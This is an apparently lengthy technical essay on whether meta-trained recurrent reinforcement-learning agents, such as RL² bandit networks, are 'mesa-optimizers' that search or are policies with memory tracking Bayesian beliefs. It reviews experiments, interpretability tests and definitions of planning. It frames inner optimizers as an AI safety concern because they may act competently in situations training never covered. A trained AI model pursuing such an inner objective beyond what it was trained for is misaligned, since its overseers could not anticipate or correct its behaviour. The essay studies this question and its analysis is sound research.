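Hubinger and colleagues wrote that this research "seems the closest" to producing mesa-optimizers, but there they reported only that the 2016 groups claimed to have trained networks with their own learning procedures. They made a stronger claim in an earlier footnote, citing the RL² experiments as a demonstration that recurrent networks can learn optimization algorithms. They suggested that training might therefore produce a complete planning agent even with no planning built in.

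The argument that these networks are learned optimizers starts by defining a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function from an agent's data to a policy. A trained meta-RL network fits this definition because its history of actions and rewards determines its hidden state, which in turn determines how it will act from then on. This function also differs from the outer loop, the algorithm that trained the network. It explores in its own way, and it can respond strongly to a single reward, which the outer loop cannot do.

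Training could produce a second learner partly because the first, the outer loop, changes the weights too rarely to improve choices within a task. In the simplest bandit experiment that Wang and colleagues ran, the outer loop went through all 100 pulls of a task before each weight update, so any improvement between the first pull and the hundredth had to come from the activations. Updating the weights after every pull wouldn't have helped much. A change small enough to preserve what the network has learned about bandits in general would be too small to reflect the result of a single pull, and a larger change would carry over into the next task, where the same arm has a new payoff. The hidden state avoids both problems because it can change by any amount and is reset for each task.

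Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when this division of labour is worthwhile. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose a family of tasks has N members, each needing a completely different policy, and training supplies P bits in total. Of these, f(x) bits go into building a learner that supplies x bits of its own on every task, and the N tasks share the rest. Each task then receives (P − f(x))/N + x bits. If building the learner takes 10 bits for every bit it supplies, so that f(x) = 10x, each task receives P/N + x(1 − 10/N) bits, so building a learner helps when there are more than ten tasks.

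The model gives a reason to expect adaptation during a lifetime, but much less reason to expect search. It seems to favour an inner optimizer strongly for bandits with random payoffs, which form an endless family, because it assumes that every task needs its own policy. In fact, a single rule based on counting wins and losses works for every bandit. Counting also narrows the options, which is all that a bit measures here, without comparing any plans. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about tic-tac-toe, which simple rules can play perfectly.

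Supporters of the optimizer reading also pointed to Wang and colleagues' theory that the prefrontal cortex learns in the same way. If the theory is right, the same arrangement supports human reasoning, and the small networks could be early versions of something that scales. That is a reason to care about the networks, but it is little evidence of what they compute. The mouse experiments leave open whether reward trains the recurrent part of the brain's system at all, and people's ability to plan wouldn't show that a network of 48 units plans.

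Some participants in the 2020 debate settled on the weaker claim that the networks were "mesa-learners", a new term for trained models that keep learning, whether or not they search. They still found this more worrying than a thermostat or a set of fixed reflexes, because a learner can respond to an unfamiliar situation with behaviour that nobody saw during training. They also admitted that there is no sharp line between a learning algorithm and a very good model of the training tasks.

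The bandit tasks described above show how blurred the line is between a learned optimizer and a policy with memory. An agent that always faces the same two arms, with the left one paying more, needs no memory, because training can fix the choice in the weights. If the better arm differs between lifetimes, with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent has to keep one number, the probability that the left arm is better. If the payoffs can take any values, it needs four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. If the payoffs also drift, it has to discount old results, and if the speed of the drift varies, it has to estimate that too. By this point the agent is doing much of what a statistician would call learning, but no single step added a learning algorithm.

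The phrase "an algorithm inside the network" can also mislead, because it suggests a small agent sitting within a larger one. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this picture. They use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole trained network, if the network's computation is an optimization process.

### Four conditions that ordinary training often meets

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that inner learners appear in almost every reinforcement learning agent, which would make them matter more for safety than if they appeared only in specially built experiments. It calls RL² an instance of learned optimization and lists four conditions under which learned optimization arises in reinforcement learning: the agent's observations correlate with its reward, they also correlate with its past actions, the agent has a memory that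 lasts from step to step, and its training covers a distribution of tasks.

The 2016 networks received their last reward as an input, but an agent can also meet the condition on reward by observing what produced it. An agent in a maze, for example, can see that it has reached the target. A bandit task provides no such observation. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input and left everything else in place, the networks scored no better than chance on any bandit task, including the easiest, where one arm paid off 90% of the time and the other 10%. Conjecture treats bandits as the exception, since in most games and robotics tasks the rewards come from states that the agent can observe.

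The condition on actions matters because a network of this kind outputs a probability for each action, and a separate step draws the action at random from those probabilities. Unless the network receives information about the result of the draw, it can't match a reward to the arm that produced it. The 2016 networks received their last action as an input. In robot and maze tasks, the observations usually show the effect of the agent's movement.

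Recurrent networks have the required memory by design. Conjecture adds that an agent without internal memory can sometimes use its environment instead, and cites an experiment by Deverett and colleagues (2019) in which simple agents learned to do so. For instance, an agent might stand in a particular place to mark what it has found. This is harder to learn because training can't send error signals backwards through the environment as it can through a network's own activations.

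On the distribution of tasks, Conjecture argues that most single tasks are really families of tasks. An agent that starts a maze at a random point needs a policy that works from every starting point. If its actions are partly random, it reaches the same corner by different routes and with different contents in its memory, and its policy has to work in all these cases. Conjecture admits that this argument is somewhat pedantic.

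These conditions make an inner learner possible and useful, but they don't guarantee that training finds a good one, and the 2016 results are mixed. On the two-photograph version of Harlow's task, Wang and colleagues trained many copies of their stronger design and of a simpler one, starting from different random weights. With the best training settings they found, 43% of the copies of the stronger design and 26% of the copies of the simpler one performed as well as the task allows. Duan and colleagues also report that results in the maze varied greatly with the starting weights. The weaker copies may have adapted to some extent, so these figures don't refute Conjecture, but they suggest that its phrase "pretty much inevitable" is too strong when applied to good inner learners.

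The fourth condition has a bigger problem. If one maze with several starting points counts as a family of tasks, then an agent that looks at the wall in front of it and turns left has "adapted to the task", and very few trained agents fail to meet the condition. Conjecture acknowledges that its argument blurs the boundary between RL² and an agent that merely adapts as it goes along. The title's conclusion, that almost every such agent does learned optimization, is then hard to distinguish from the policy reading. The two sides agree that almost every such agent does this, but differ over what to call it and whether it is anything special. Conjecture itself sees the danger in agents that search or plan, which it expects to emerge as such systems grow.

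### Why any good policy here must use its history

The policy reading starts with a simpler agent. A network trained to play the video game Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is high and down when it is low. Its behavior changes with the situation while its weights stay fixed, and nobody infers that it contains a second learning algorithm. If the network sees only one frame at a time, it has to remember the previous frame to work out which way the ball is moving and play well. Its actions then depend on its history as well as the current frame. An agent playing a bandit also has to work out a hidden fact from what it has observed, in this case the payoff of each arm.

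Such tasks strongly favour memory. If two arms pay off with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the better arm is equally likely to be on either side, any policy that ignores its history earns 0.5 per pull on average. An agent that uses the result of its first pull can do better on the second. After a win, it has found the good arm with probability 0.9, so it should stay. After a loss, the other arm is the good one with probability 0.9, so it should switch. Either way, its expected reward on the second pull is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Any training process that is at all effective at raising reward on this task will therefore produce a network that uses its history. Such a network improves within each lifetime while its weights stay fixed, which is what the experiments found.

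The 2016 papers make this point themselves. Duan and colleagues say that their formulation "essentially constructs a partially observable MDP", which the outer loop then solves. The agent can't observe which decision process it faces. They trace the idea to the engineer A. A. Feldbaum's 1960 work on "dual control". A dual controller has to use the same actions to steer a system and to find out how it behaves. Feldbaum pointed out that one could in principle compute the best way to do both, but that this would usually be impractical. Wang and colleagues likewise define their agent's action at each step as a function of everything that has happened since its lifetime began.

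These results barely help decide whether the networks search. One hypothesis is that a network compares options internally, and the other is that it applies a well-tuned rule to its memory. Evidence changes the odds between them by a factor equal to its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Both hypotheses predict that the network will explore early, settle on a good arm and keep improving after its weights are frozen, so observing this behavior gives a factor close to 1 and leaves the odds almost unchanged.

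The 2019 definition leads to the same conclusion because it depends on internal structure, not behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues add that researchers had no precise general definition of "optimizer" to check a network against. In the 2020 debate, even people who expected mesa-optimization to be a serious problem accepted that these results were not evidence about internal structure.

Defenders of the optimizer reading replied that if the result followed from basic theory, it should not have surprised researchers at DeepMind, most of whom had published on machine learning. They also pointed out that a separate group at OpenAI and Berkeley described its own result in the same terms, as learning in the network's activations.

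The shared vocabulary is easy to explain, because a policy can respond to its observations and also learn something about its task. Someone who knew that the best policy uses memory could still reasonably have found the scores surprising, because the theory doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find a policy anywhere near the best one. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, for example, RL² training fell well short of a policy that the same network could represent. The experiments were therefore informative about how far outer-loop training can get, but this reason for surprise has nothing to do with search.

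The bandit networks learned something better than the simple rule that a critic in the debate suggested they might be using, which is to pick the option with the best recent rewards about 90% of the time and pick at random otherwise. Such a rule explores, exploits and improves with the network's weights fixed. But epsilon-greedy choice, which is a rule of this type, averaged a total reward of only 77.4 with 10 arms and 100 pulls, well below RL². The networks need not have learned to search, because UCB1's simple formula did almost as well as RL² on the same problems.

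The optimizer reading holds if "search" means any process that uses results to narrow down what to do. The bandit networks search in this sense, but so does every competent agent that acts under uncertainty, and it is hard to imagine a highly capable system that couldn't adapt without changing its weights. Under this broad definition, the claim was never in doubt and the experiments added nothing to it. The claim would be informative if "search" required the network to generate options and score them, but the experiments don't support that version.

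### Did the learning just happen?

Part of the excitement in 2020 came from the idea that nobody had been trying to build a learner. By this account, the researchers trained a network with memory on a series of similar tasks, and a second learning algorithm appeared inside it. If learners arise so easily, developers could create them by accident.

The 2016 papers describe their experiments differently. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that the key idea is to train a recurrent network so that it implements a free-standing reinforcement learning procedure. Duan and colleagues describe a process in which the agent "is encouraged to learn a 'fast' reinforcement learning algorithm". Both groups chose the tasks, inputs, memory resets and scoring with that aim.

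Yet Wang and colleagues also write that their key result "emerges naturally from the setup rather than being specially engineered", and the 2018 paper calls meta-learning an "emergent effect" of its three premises. These statements are consistent if we separate the conditions from the algorithm. The researchers engineered the conditions but did not write the rule for choosing arms, and training could have produced many different rules. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, the learning disappeared entirely, which shows how much depended on the conditions.

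Botvinick's recollection may still be accurate, since the group may have noticed the effect before it designed the experiments in the published paper. Such an accident would be evidence about how easily inner learners arise when a laboratory trains recurrent agents on varied tasks, but not about whether those learners search.

### Stay after a win, switch after a loss

The difference between a network's behaviour and the mechanism behind it is easiest to see in a task small enough to solve by hand. In the two-armed bandit discussed earlier, whose payoffs can be anything between 0 and 1, the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" is optimal for two pulls. The rule needs only the last action and the last reward. The 2016 networks received both as inputs, so a network could follow the rule without using its hidden state.

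For lifetimes of up to three pulls, no policy does better. The best third pull is in doubt in only two cases, and both are ties. If the first two pulls were a win and then a loss on the same arm, both arms have an expected reward of 1/2. If each arm has lost once, both have an expected reward of 1/3.

The rule first fails in lifetimes of four pulls, where it leads to two mistakes. If the first arm gives a win, a win and then a loss, the agent switches to the untried arm, which has an expected payoff of 0.5. It should stay, because an arm with two wins and one loss has an expected payoff of (2 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 2) = 0.6. If the agent instead loses on the first arm, switches, and then wins and loses on the second, it returns to the first arm, which has an expected payoff of 1/3, even though the second arm's is 1/2.

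| Pulls in a lifetime | Highest possible expected reward | Stay or switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 1.667 | 1.667 |
| 4 | 2.278 | 2.256 |

The earlier comparison on two pulls involved the reflex and the counter, which picks the arm with the larger estimated payoff. A third network, the planner, works through every possible sequence of remaining pulls and results and picks the arm that leads to the highest expected total. If the counter and the planner both switch when the arms tie, all three networks make identical choices after every possible history in lifetimes of up to three pulls, so no amount of testing on those tasks could tell them apart.

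The reflex would even pass the usual test for learning inside a network, which is whether reward improves while the weights are frozen. Its expected reward rises from 0.500 on the first pull to 0.583 on the second, though it stores nothing in its hidden state. Improvement with frozen weights is therefore not enough to show that a network contains a learning algorithm in any interesting sense.

A fourth pull distinguishes the reflex from the other two networks. The reflex chooses wrongly after two histories, each of which occurs in one lifetime out of twelve. Together, these mistakes lower its expected reward by 0.022, or about 1%. Total reward varies so much between bandits that an average over 1,000 of them, the number Duan and colleagues used, would have a random error of about 0.04, nearly twice the difference. A researcher comparing scores would therefore probably miss the difference,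 but could easily find it by checking what each network did after two wins followed by a loss.

Even that check can't distinguish the counter from the planner, because with four pulls they make the same choice after every history. Their choices differ only in longer lifetimes, where trying an arm with the lower expected reward can increase the total. Suppose one arm has 11 wins and 9 losses, the other is untried, and 80 pulls remain. The counter stays with the first arm, whose expected reward is 12/22, or about 0.545. The planner tries the second because it has plenty of time to benefit if that arm turns out to be better.

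Longer lifetimes do rule out some mechanisms. In the long run, the stay-or-switch reflex averages a reward of about 0.591 per pull on these bandits, while an agent that knew the better arm would average 0.667. Over 100 pulls, this shortfall gives the reflex a regret of about 7.5. Thompson sampling has much lower regret than that, and Wang and colleagues' network had lower regret still, so the network was not using the reflex.

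The network also cannot have been looking up its answers in a table. A table for four pulls would be easy to store, because a network that always makes the same choice after the same results can face only 15 different histories. For 100 pulls, even a table indexed by the four counts alone would need about 4.4 million entries. The recurrent part of Wang and colleagues' network had about 10,000 weights, so it must have found some compact way to turn a history into a choice.

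That still leaves many candidates. In the example with 11 wins and 9 losses, a counter that adds a suitable bonus for untried arms would make the same choice as the planner without considering future pulls. Longer and more varied tasks rule out particular formulas, but for any planner, some formula makes nearly the same choices. A network's behaviour can therefore show that it does better than a given simple rule, but not that it does so by searching.

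### Where the two readings part

Much of the disagreement is about how much comparison a search needs. Picking the option with the highest score can't be sufficient, because an image classifier does that with its labels, and Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers in general are not optimizers. A bandit network that estimates both payoffs and picks the larger looks like a simple case of the 2019 definition, but its scores would have to stand for something like how much reward each option will bring, and the network would have to use them as such. Even if comparing two payoff estimates counts as search, it must still be shown that the bandit networks hold such estimates. A stricter standard that requires the network to look ahead would need evidence of planning, which the bandit scores don't provide.

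Another question is whether the mechanism matters when the behaviour is the same. Some people in the 2020 debate held that a network which reproduces the choices of a searching agent is as dangerous as the agent itself. This must be right within the training tasks, because only choices have effects, but the difference would appear in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to generalise well because it computes an action for each new case, whereas tuned rules cover only the kinds of case that shaped them. The concern about mesa-optimizers is largely about competent behaviour in situations that training never covered, so on their account the mechanism matters even when the training scores are identical.

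Wang and colleagues made a limited test of this kind of generality. They trained networks on five families of two-armed bandits and tested them on all five. In one family, the payoffs of the two arms were independent. In the other four, they were linked so that they always added to 1. One of these linked families allowed any such pair, and the other three used only 0.9 and 0.1, 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.6 and 0.4. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than a network trained on independent arms, and that network did worse than they did on linked arms. Among the linked families, networks trained on 0.9 and 0.1 or on 0.75 and 0.25 did about as well on payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4 as networks trained on those payoffs, or slightly better. Networks trained on 0.6 and 0.4 transferred poorly to the other linked families.

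Each network had learned a policy for its own task family, with that family's regularities fixed in its weights, as the policy reading holds. This is also compatible with the optimizer reading, because every learning algorithm has built-in assumptions. Thompson sampling, for example, also does worse with the wrong prior. How well a learner transfers shows how general its assumptions are, but not whether it searches, since a narrow learner could search and a broad one could use a formula.

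Evidence from inside the networks could help decide between the two readings. If a bandit network's hidden state held an estimate for each arm, and changing that estimate changed the network's choice in the expected direction, that would rule out the reflex and make a small comparison plausible. If the network also represented future pulls and their results before it acted, the case for search would be much stronger. If its hidden state held only a running summary of wins and losses, and a fixed rule mapped that summary to an arm, the policy reading would explain everything the network does.

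## Whether the activations track Bayesian beliefs about the task

Bayesian theory suggests looking inside a bandit network for a belief, which gives a probability to each task the agent might be facing. This belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the agent's history would improve its decisions. In a bandit, the wins and losses on each arm are enough to calculate the belief.

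In 2019 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that meta-training pushes a network towards the Bayesian solution, with the sufficient statistics stored in its hidden state. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested both the predicted behaviour and the predicted internal state in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020).

### How training on many tasks leads to Bayesian predictions

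The argument is simplest for prediction, where the agent doesn't have to explore. Suppose a program picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 3/4 of the time and the other 1/4. The program flips the chosen coin repeatedly. The network sees the results but isn't told which coin it is, and before each flip it outputs a probability q of heads. Its loss is −log q if the coin lands heads and −log(1 − q) if it lands tails.

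If the first flip is heads, there is a 3/4 probability that the coin is the one that favours heads. The next flip is therefore heads with probability (3/4 × 3/4) + (1/4 × 1/4) = 5/8. In training lifetimes that begin with heads, the second flip is heads about 5/8 of the time, so if the network predicts heads with probability q, its average loss on that flip is −(5/8) log q − (3/8) log(1 − q). The loss is lowest where (5/8)/q = (3/8)/(1 − q), which gives q = 5/8. Training that lowers the loss moves the network towards the Bayesian answer, although the program doesn't contain Bayes' rule.

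The same reasoning works for any history and any family of tasks. The output with the lowest expected loss is

P(next | history) = Σ P(task | history) × P(next | task, history),

where the sum runs over the possible tasks. Each task contributes its own prediction, weighted by how probable that task now is.

The family of tasks also determines what the network has to remember. With these two coins, each head multiplies the odds by three and each tail divides them by three, so the network needs only the number of heads minus the number of tails. If the coin can have any bias, with all values equally likely, the network needs both counts, and the formula for the right prediction is the same as for a bandit arm's expected payoff, with heads as wins and tails as losses.

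### From beliefs to actions

Ortega and colleagues' formula for actions follows in the same way, with the best action taking the place of the next flip. Imagine a player who knows the task and takes action a with probability π*(a | task). If we train a network to predict this player's choice from the history alone, the output with the lowest expected loss is

π(a | history) = Σ P(task | history) × π*(a | task).

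The network's action probabilities are then the best actions for each possible task, averaged with weights given by the posterior over tasks. Only the results of the agent's past actions should change that posterior, not the actions themselves, because the agent chose them without knowing the task.

Thompson sampling gives these same probabilities, and following them doesn't maximize reward. In the bandit with payoffs of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula picks an arm again only 90% of the time after that arm pays out. It therefore earns an average of (0.9 × 0.82) + (0.1 × 0.18) = 0.756 on the next pull, while always staying earns 0.82.

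The networks of 2016 trained on reward, not on the choices of a player who knew the task, so their optimum is different. For a bandit, Mikulik and colleagues write it as a recursion. The value of pulling arm a with belief b is

Q(a, b) = Σ P(r | a, b) × [r + γ max Q(a′, b′)],

where the sum runs over the possible rewards r, b′ is the belief after seeing r, and the maximum is over the next arm a′. The best action is the one with the highest Q.

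Both formulas use the history only through the belief, so either kind of training favours a network that keeps track of it. But the first turns the belief into an action by averaging, and the second by looking ahead through every possible sequence of pulls and results. A network could reach the second optimum by carrying out that recursion as it runs or by having learned its answers, and the theory doesn't determine which. The theory also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it, but the earlier results on bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls show that training can fail to find it.

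### Can the network and the Bayesian agent stand in for each other?

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks with known solutions: ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits. Each lifetime lasted 20 steps. They trained ten LSTMs on each task, for 10 million steps in the prediction tasks and 100 million in the bandits. They used the Gittins index as the optimal bandit player, which closely approximates the true optimum when there are only 20 pulls.

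The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayesian agents, and stayed close to them when lifetimes ran to 30 steps, ten more than in training. All ten copies ended up with nearly the same policy, though they differed early in training.

The team compared the agents' internal workings using a test from theoretical computer science. A network with frozen weights is a state machine, which has a state, a rule for updating the state after each input, and a rule for producing an output. A Bayesian agent that keeps counts is also a state machine. Machine A simulates machine B if we can translate every state of B into a state of A so that, after any input, B's new state translates into A's new state and the outputs agree. If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

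Hidden states are lists of continuous numbers, so an exact translation is too much to ask. Mikulik and colleagues trained a second neural network to translate as well as it could, using 500 lifetimes, and tested it on 500 others. They measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when a machine acted from a translated state. These are the median results for a coin and for a two-armed bandit, where every bias or payoff was equally likely:

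| Difference | Coin, untrained | Coin, trained | Bandit, untrained | Bandit, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 3.178 | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Network to Bayesian: state | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| Network to Bayesian: output | 0.162 | 0.0006 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Bayesian to network: state | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| Bayesian to network: output | 0.152 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.104 |

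For the coin task, behaviour and output differences measure how far apart two sets of predictions are, with zero meaning identical. For the bandit task, they are differences in reward, averaged per pull judging by their size.

Translating from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, but for the bandit the state error was already low before training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because an untrained network's random connections send almost every history to a different hidden state, from which a flexible translator can work out the wins and losses. Recovering these counts from a hidden state is therefore little evidence that the network uses them. The low output difference adds little, because once the translator has recovered the counts, the test compares the network's reward with the optimal player's, which the behavioural test had already done.

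Translating the other way is more revealing because it puts a Bayesian belief into the network and tests what the network does with it. This worked moderately well for the coin. On the bandit, the trained network lost 0.104 per pull when it acted from translated beliefs, almost as much as an untrained network loses in normal play. On the two bandits with normally distributed rewards, the losses were 0.430 and 0.068, compared with 0.415 and 0.083 for untrained networks playing normally. The paper understates these results when it says only that the networks "do not always simulate" the Bayesian agent accurately.

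Mikulik and colleagues think this happens because the networks retain more information than they need. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, so they put the Bayesian agent in the same state, but they may put the network in two different states. If they do, no translation can determine the network's state from the counts alone. Training doesn't push the network to merge the two states, since keeping them separate doesn't reduce reward.

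The method probably also contributed to the failure. A bandit network's state had 512 dimensions, and the translated belief determined only the four directions in which the state varied most. The transplant left the rest at their averages. Those four accounted for 96% of the variation, but the choice of arm could depend on the others. The failure could therefore mean either that the network uses the counts in a form that the transplant damaged, or that it uses something else that earns the same reward.

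One NeurIPS reviewer of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) suggested that the mismatch might come from accidental patterns the networks had picked up, which could change their behaviour on unfamiliar tasks. Another reviewer could not tell how much of the structural match was due to the translator.

### What an inner learner learns first

The order in which a learner picks up the parts of a problem is also a clue to how it learns. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared ordinary networks learning one problem by gradient descent on their weights with LSTMs that had trained on many problems and then learned a new one with their weights fixed.

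In the first experiment, each problem was an unknown linear function with two inputs and two outputs. Such a function splits into independent components of different strengths. The ordinary network learned the strong components first, and took about nine times as long to learn a component that was 50 times weaker. The LSTM took only 1.05 times as long, and needed about a thousandth as many examples as the ordinary network.

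In the second experiment, each function was a sum of five sine waves. The ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the highest frequency as the lowest. For the LSTM, the ratio was 1.5. Rabinowitz found the same contrast in a third set of tasks, contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on a cue.

In both regression experiments, exact or nearly exact Bayesian inference also learned all the components together. An LSTM trained on a single fixed function learned it in stages, as the ordinary network had, so the LSTM's design doesn't explain the simultaneous learning. The results are evidence against the idea that the outer loop builds a small copy of itself that runs ordinary gradient descent in the activations. They don't rule out every gradient method, since gradient descent with suitable rescaling can learn strong and weak components at the same speed.

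The resemblance to Bayesian inference weakened outside the usual range of training problems. When a component was stronger than 95% of those in training, the LSTM learned only part of it, and the shortfall grew with the component's strength. An exact Bayesian learner with the same prior would have learned it almost perfectly, because the prior makes such components rare but not impossible, and the data contained very little noise. The LSTM's learned procedure matched Bayesian inference on common problems, where errors would have raised its training loss the most.

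### Tasks where reward alone was not enough

Mikulik and colleagues tested only tasks whose hidden facts stayed the same throughout a lifetime. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to a wider range of tasks. In its dynamic bandits, each arm switches between two reward probabilities. In its Tiger task, the agent loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger and gains 10 if it opens the door hiding a treasure. It can listen for the tiger, which loses it 1 point, but what it hears is right only 70% or 80% of the time. In the dynamic version, the tiger has a 10% chance of moving at each step. The paper also tests a cart that has to find out which end of a track is its goal, and an "oracle bandit" based on Wang and colleagues' task with the informative eleventh arm.

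Kuo and colleagues compared two agents. One was plain RL², with all its weights trained on reward. The other had a recurrent part trained only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy network trained on reward to choose actions. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model of the mouse brain divides the work in the same way. In both agents, information from the recurrent part passed through a narrow layer, called the bottleneck, before it reached the choice of action. Training also penalized the predictive agent for large changes in its bottleneck's activations from one step to the next.

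Plain RL² came close to the optimal return in eight of the ten task settings. It fell short on the oracle bandit and on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy, and the predictive agent came close to the optimum on both. The table gives the error in translating the true Bayesian belief into each agent's bottleneck, in hundredths, for a selection of the settings:

| Task | Plain RL² near-optimal? | Error, plain RL² | Error, predictive agent |
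|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Yes | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical arms | Yes | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | Yes | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | Yes | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% accuracy | No | 7.10 | 2.30 |
| Cart with hidden goal | Yes | 30.51 | 13.16 |
| Oracle bandit | No | 51.29 | 2.33 |

The plain agent's error was larger in every row, by a factor of 22 on the oracle bandit and about 7 on the two-armed bandit. But a larger error did not reliably predict a worse policy. Plain RL² did well on the cart task with an error of 30.51 and badly on the harder dynamic Tiger task with an error of 7.10.

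A large error in this direction also doesn't mean the belief was missing. On the two Tiger tasks where the tiger stayed put, the translator recovered the true belief more accurately from the plain agent's bottleneck than from the predictive agent's. At 80% accuracy, the error was 0.08 for the plain agent and 0.31 for the predictive agent. The plain agent held the belief along with other information about its history, which Mikulik and colleagues had suspected was also true of their own networks.

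On the oracle bandit, the plain agent learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently go on to the target, and it lost 4 on each later pull that missed. Wang and colleagues' network had solved nearly the same task, but it received a separate input for each possible reward. Kuo and colleagues supplied only the number, so their agents had to learn to distinguish 0.3 from 0.4. The plain agent's recurrent layer still contained most of the information, since the translator recovered the true belief from it with an error of 0.51, compared with 6.45 from the bottleneck. These figures varied widely between training runs, but they suggest that the agent remembered the informative arm's reward and failed to use it to choose the target.

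Kuo and colleagues credit the improvement largely to learning by prediction. The penalty also mattered on the oracle bandit, where the difference in output after translating Bayesian beliefs into the agent rose from 0.0326 to 0.5934 when they removed it.

They also tested whether a better record of beliefs helps in new conditions. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy and tested them at 80%. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94, close to optimal, and the plain agent's was −25.56. Since the plain agent had not mastered the training task, some of this gap probably reflects poorer training rather than poorer generalization.

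### Optimization done in advance

Even if a network tracks the right beliefs, that doesn't settle whether it optimizes anything when it runs, either in updating the belief or in choosing an action.

Bayesian prediction minimizes expected loss, and the outer loop carries out that minimization during training. When another coin flip lands heads, the trained network only has to add one to a count. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls this amortized inference, which means that the answers are worked out once, during training, and the network then reuses them with little computation. This can be valuable because the exact posterior is often too hard to calculate.

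Choosing an action can work in the same way. In a simple version of the Tiger task, hints are right 80% of the time, the agent can listen as often as it likes, and the game ends when it opens a door. The best action depends only on the lead, which is how many more hints have pointed to one side than to the other. With a lead of two, the agent can be 94% sure where the tiger is. Opening the other door then gives an average reward of 3.5, while listening until the lead reaches three gives 6.4. With a lead of three, opening gives 8.3 and listening once more gives 7.9. The best policy is therefore to listen until the lead is three and then open the other door.

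Finding the threshold of three required comparing several possible futures. A network that keeps the lead in its hidden state and has that threshold built into its weights will play perfectly without comparing possible futures, so it contains the answer to an optimization problem without doing any optimization itself.

Kuo and colleagues' predictive agent shows that a small network can turn a belief into a good action in one pass. Its policy network had a single hidden layer of 32 units, and its recurrent part never received a training signal about which actions were good. The agent still came close to the optimal return on Tiger tasks that the researchers had to solve with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly compares the available actions at every belief. The 32 units might calculate a score for each action and pick the highest, but they have little room to simulate a series of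 future hints and choices. Plain RL² doesn't separate tracking beliefs from choosing actions as cleanly, so its recurrent part could in principle do more than track beliefs.

One of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the step from belief to action isn't always this simple. In chess and Go, players can see everything relevant on the board, but the best move is so hard to work out from it that programs look ahead. The reviewer added that Mikulik and colleagues' networks had no way to look ahead. A two-armed bandit is much easier, because the value of each arm changes smoothly with the counts, and 100 million training steps are plenty to learn the pattern. Researchers can check beliefs exactly only in tasks with known solutions, and stored answers also tend to be enough for those tasks.

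Changing the problem can help show whether an agent has stored its answers or optimizes at run time. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 10 instead of 100, the best rule in the simple game would be to open at a lead of two. An agent that worked out its policy at run time could switch as soon as it learned of the new penalty, while a network with a fixed threshold would keep waiting for a lead of three. But a network that had trained with many different penalties, and received the current one as an input, could have learned a threshold for each, so only a penalty well outside its training would distinguish the two.

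## Whether small recurrent agents search or plan

The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires internal search, so a network qualifies only if it uses search to get from a belief to an action.

One way is control, which means applying a fixed rule to the current input and memory without generating alternatives. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold. The threshold rule for the Tiger game is also control.

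Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. Hubinger and colleagues' definition is broader because the options can be single outputs as well as plans.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to plan, an agent must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. It doesn't need a separate, explicit model of its environment.

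An agent can search without planning, for example by estimating the payoffs of two arms and picking the arm with the higher estimate, because neither option is a sequence of actions. An agent can also keep correcting a single plan without comparing it with alternatives, which would be a plan without search, at least by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition.

Behaviour can sometimes distinguish planning from habit. In a classic experiment, a rat learns to press two levers for two flavours of food, and the experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness, away from the levers. The rat later returns to the levers, which no longer deliver food. A rat that plans avoids the lever for the flavour paired with illness, while a rat acting from habit presses both as before, because it has had no bad experience with either lever. Another test is to give the agent extra thinking time, which a planner can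 use to improve its plan. The most direct evidence comes from finding where a network's activations represent future actions, changing those activations, and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### The two-step task

Neuroscientists designed the two-step task to test the same thing as the lever experiment, but with a long series of quick choices. In 2016, Wang and colleagues used a version of it to see whether a network trained without any planning mechanism would behave like a planner.

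Each round begins in state S1, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action a1 leads to state S2 with probability 0.75 and to S3 with probability 0.25. Action a2 has the opposite probabilities. Either S2 or S3 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The better state is chosen at random for each lifetime of ten rounds, while the transition probabilities never change. The action that usually leads to the better state therefore earns (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7 per round on average, and the other earns 0.3.

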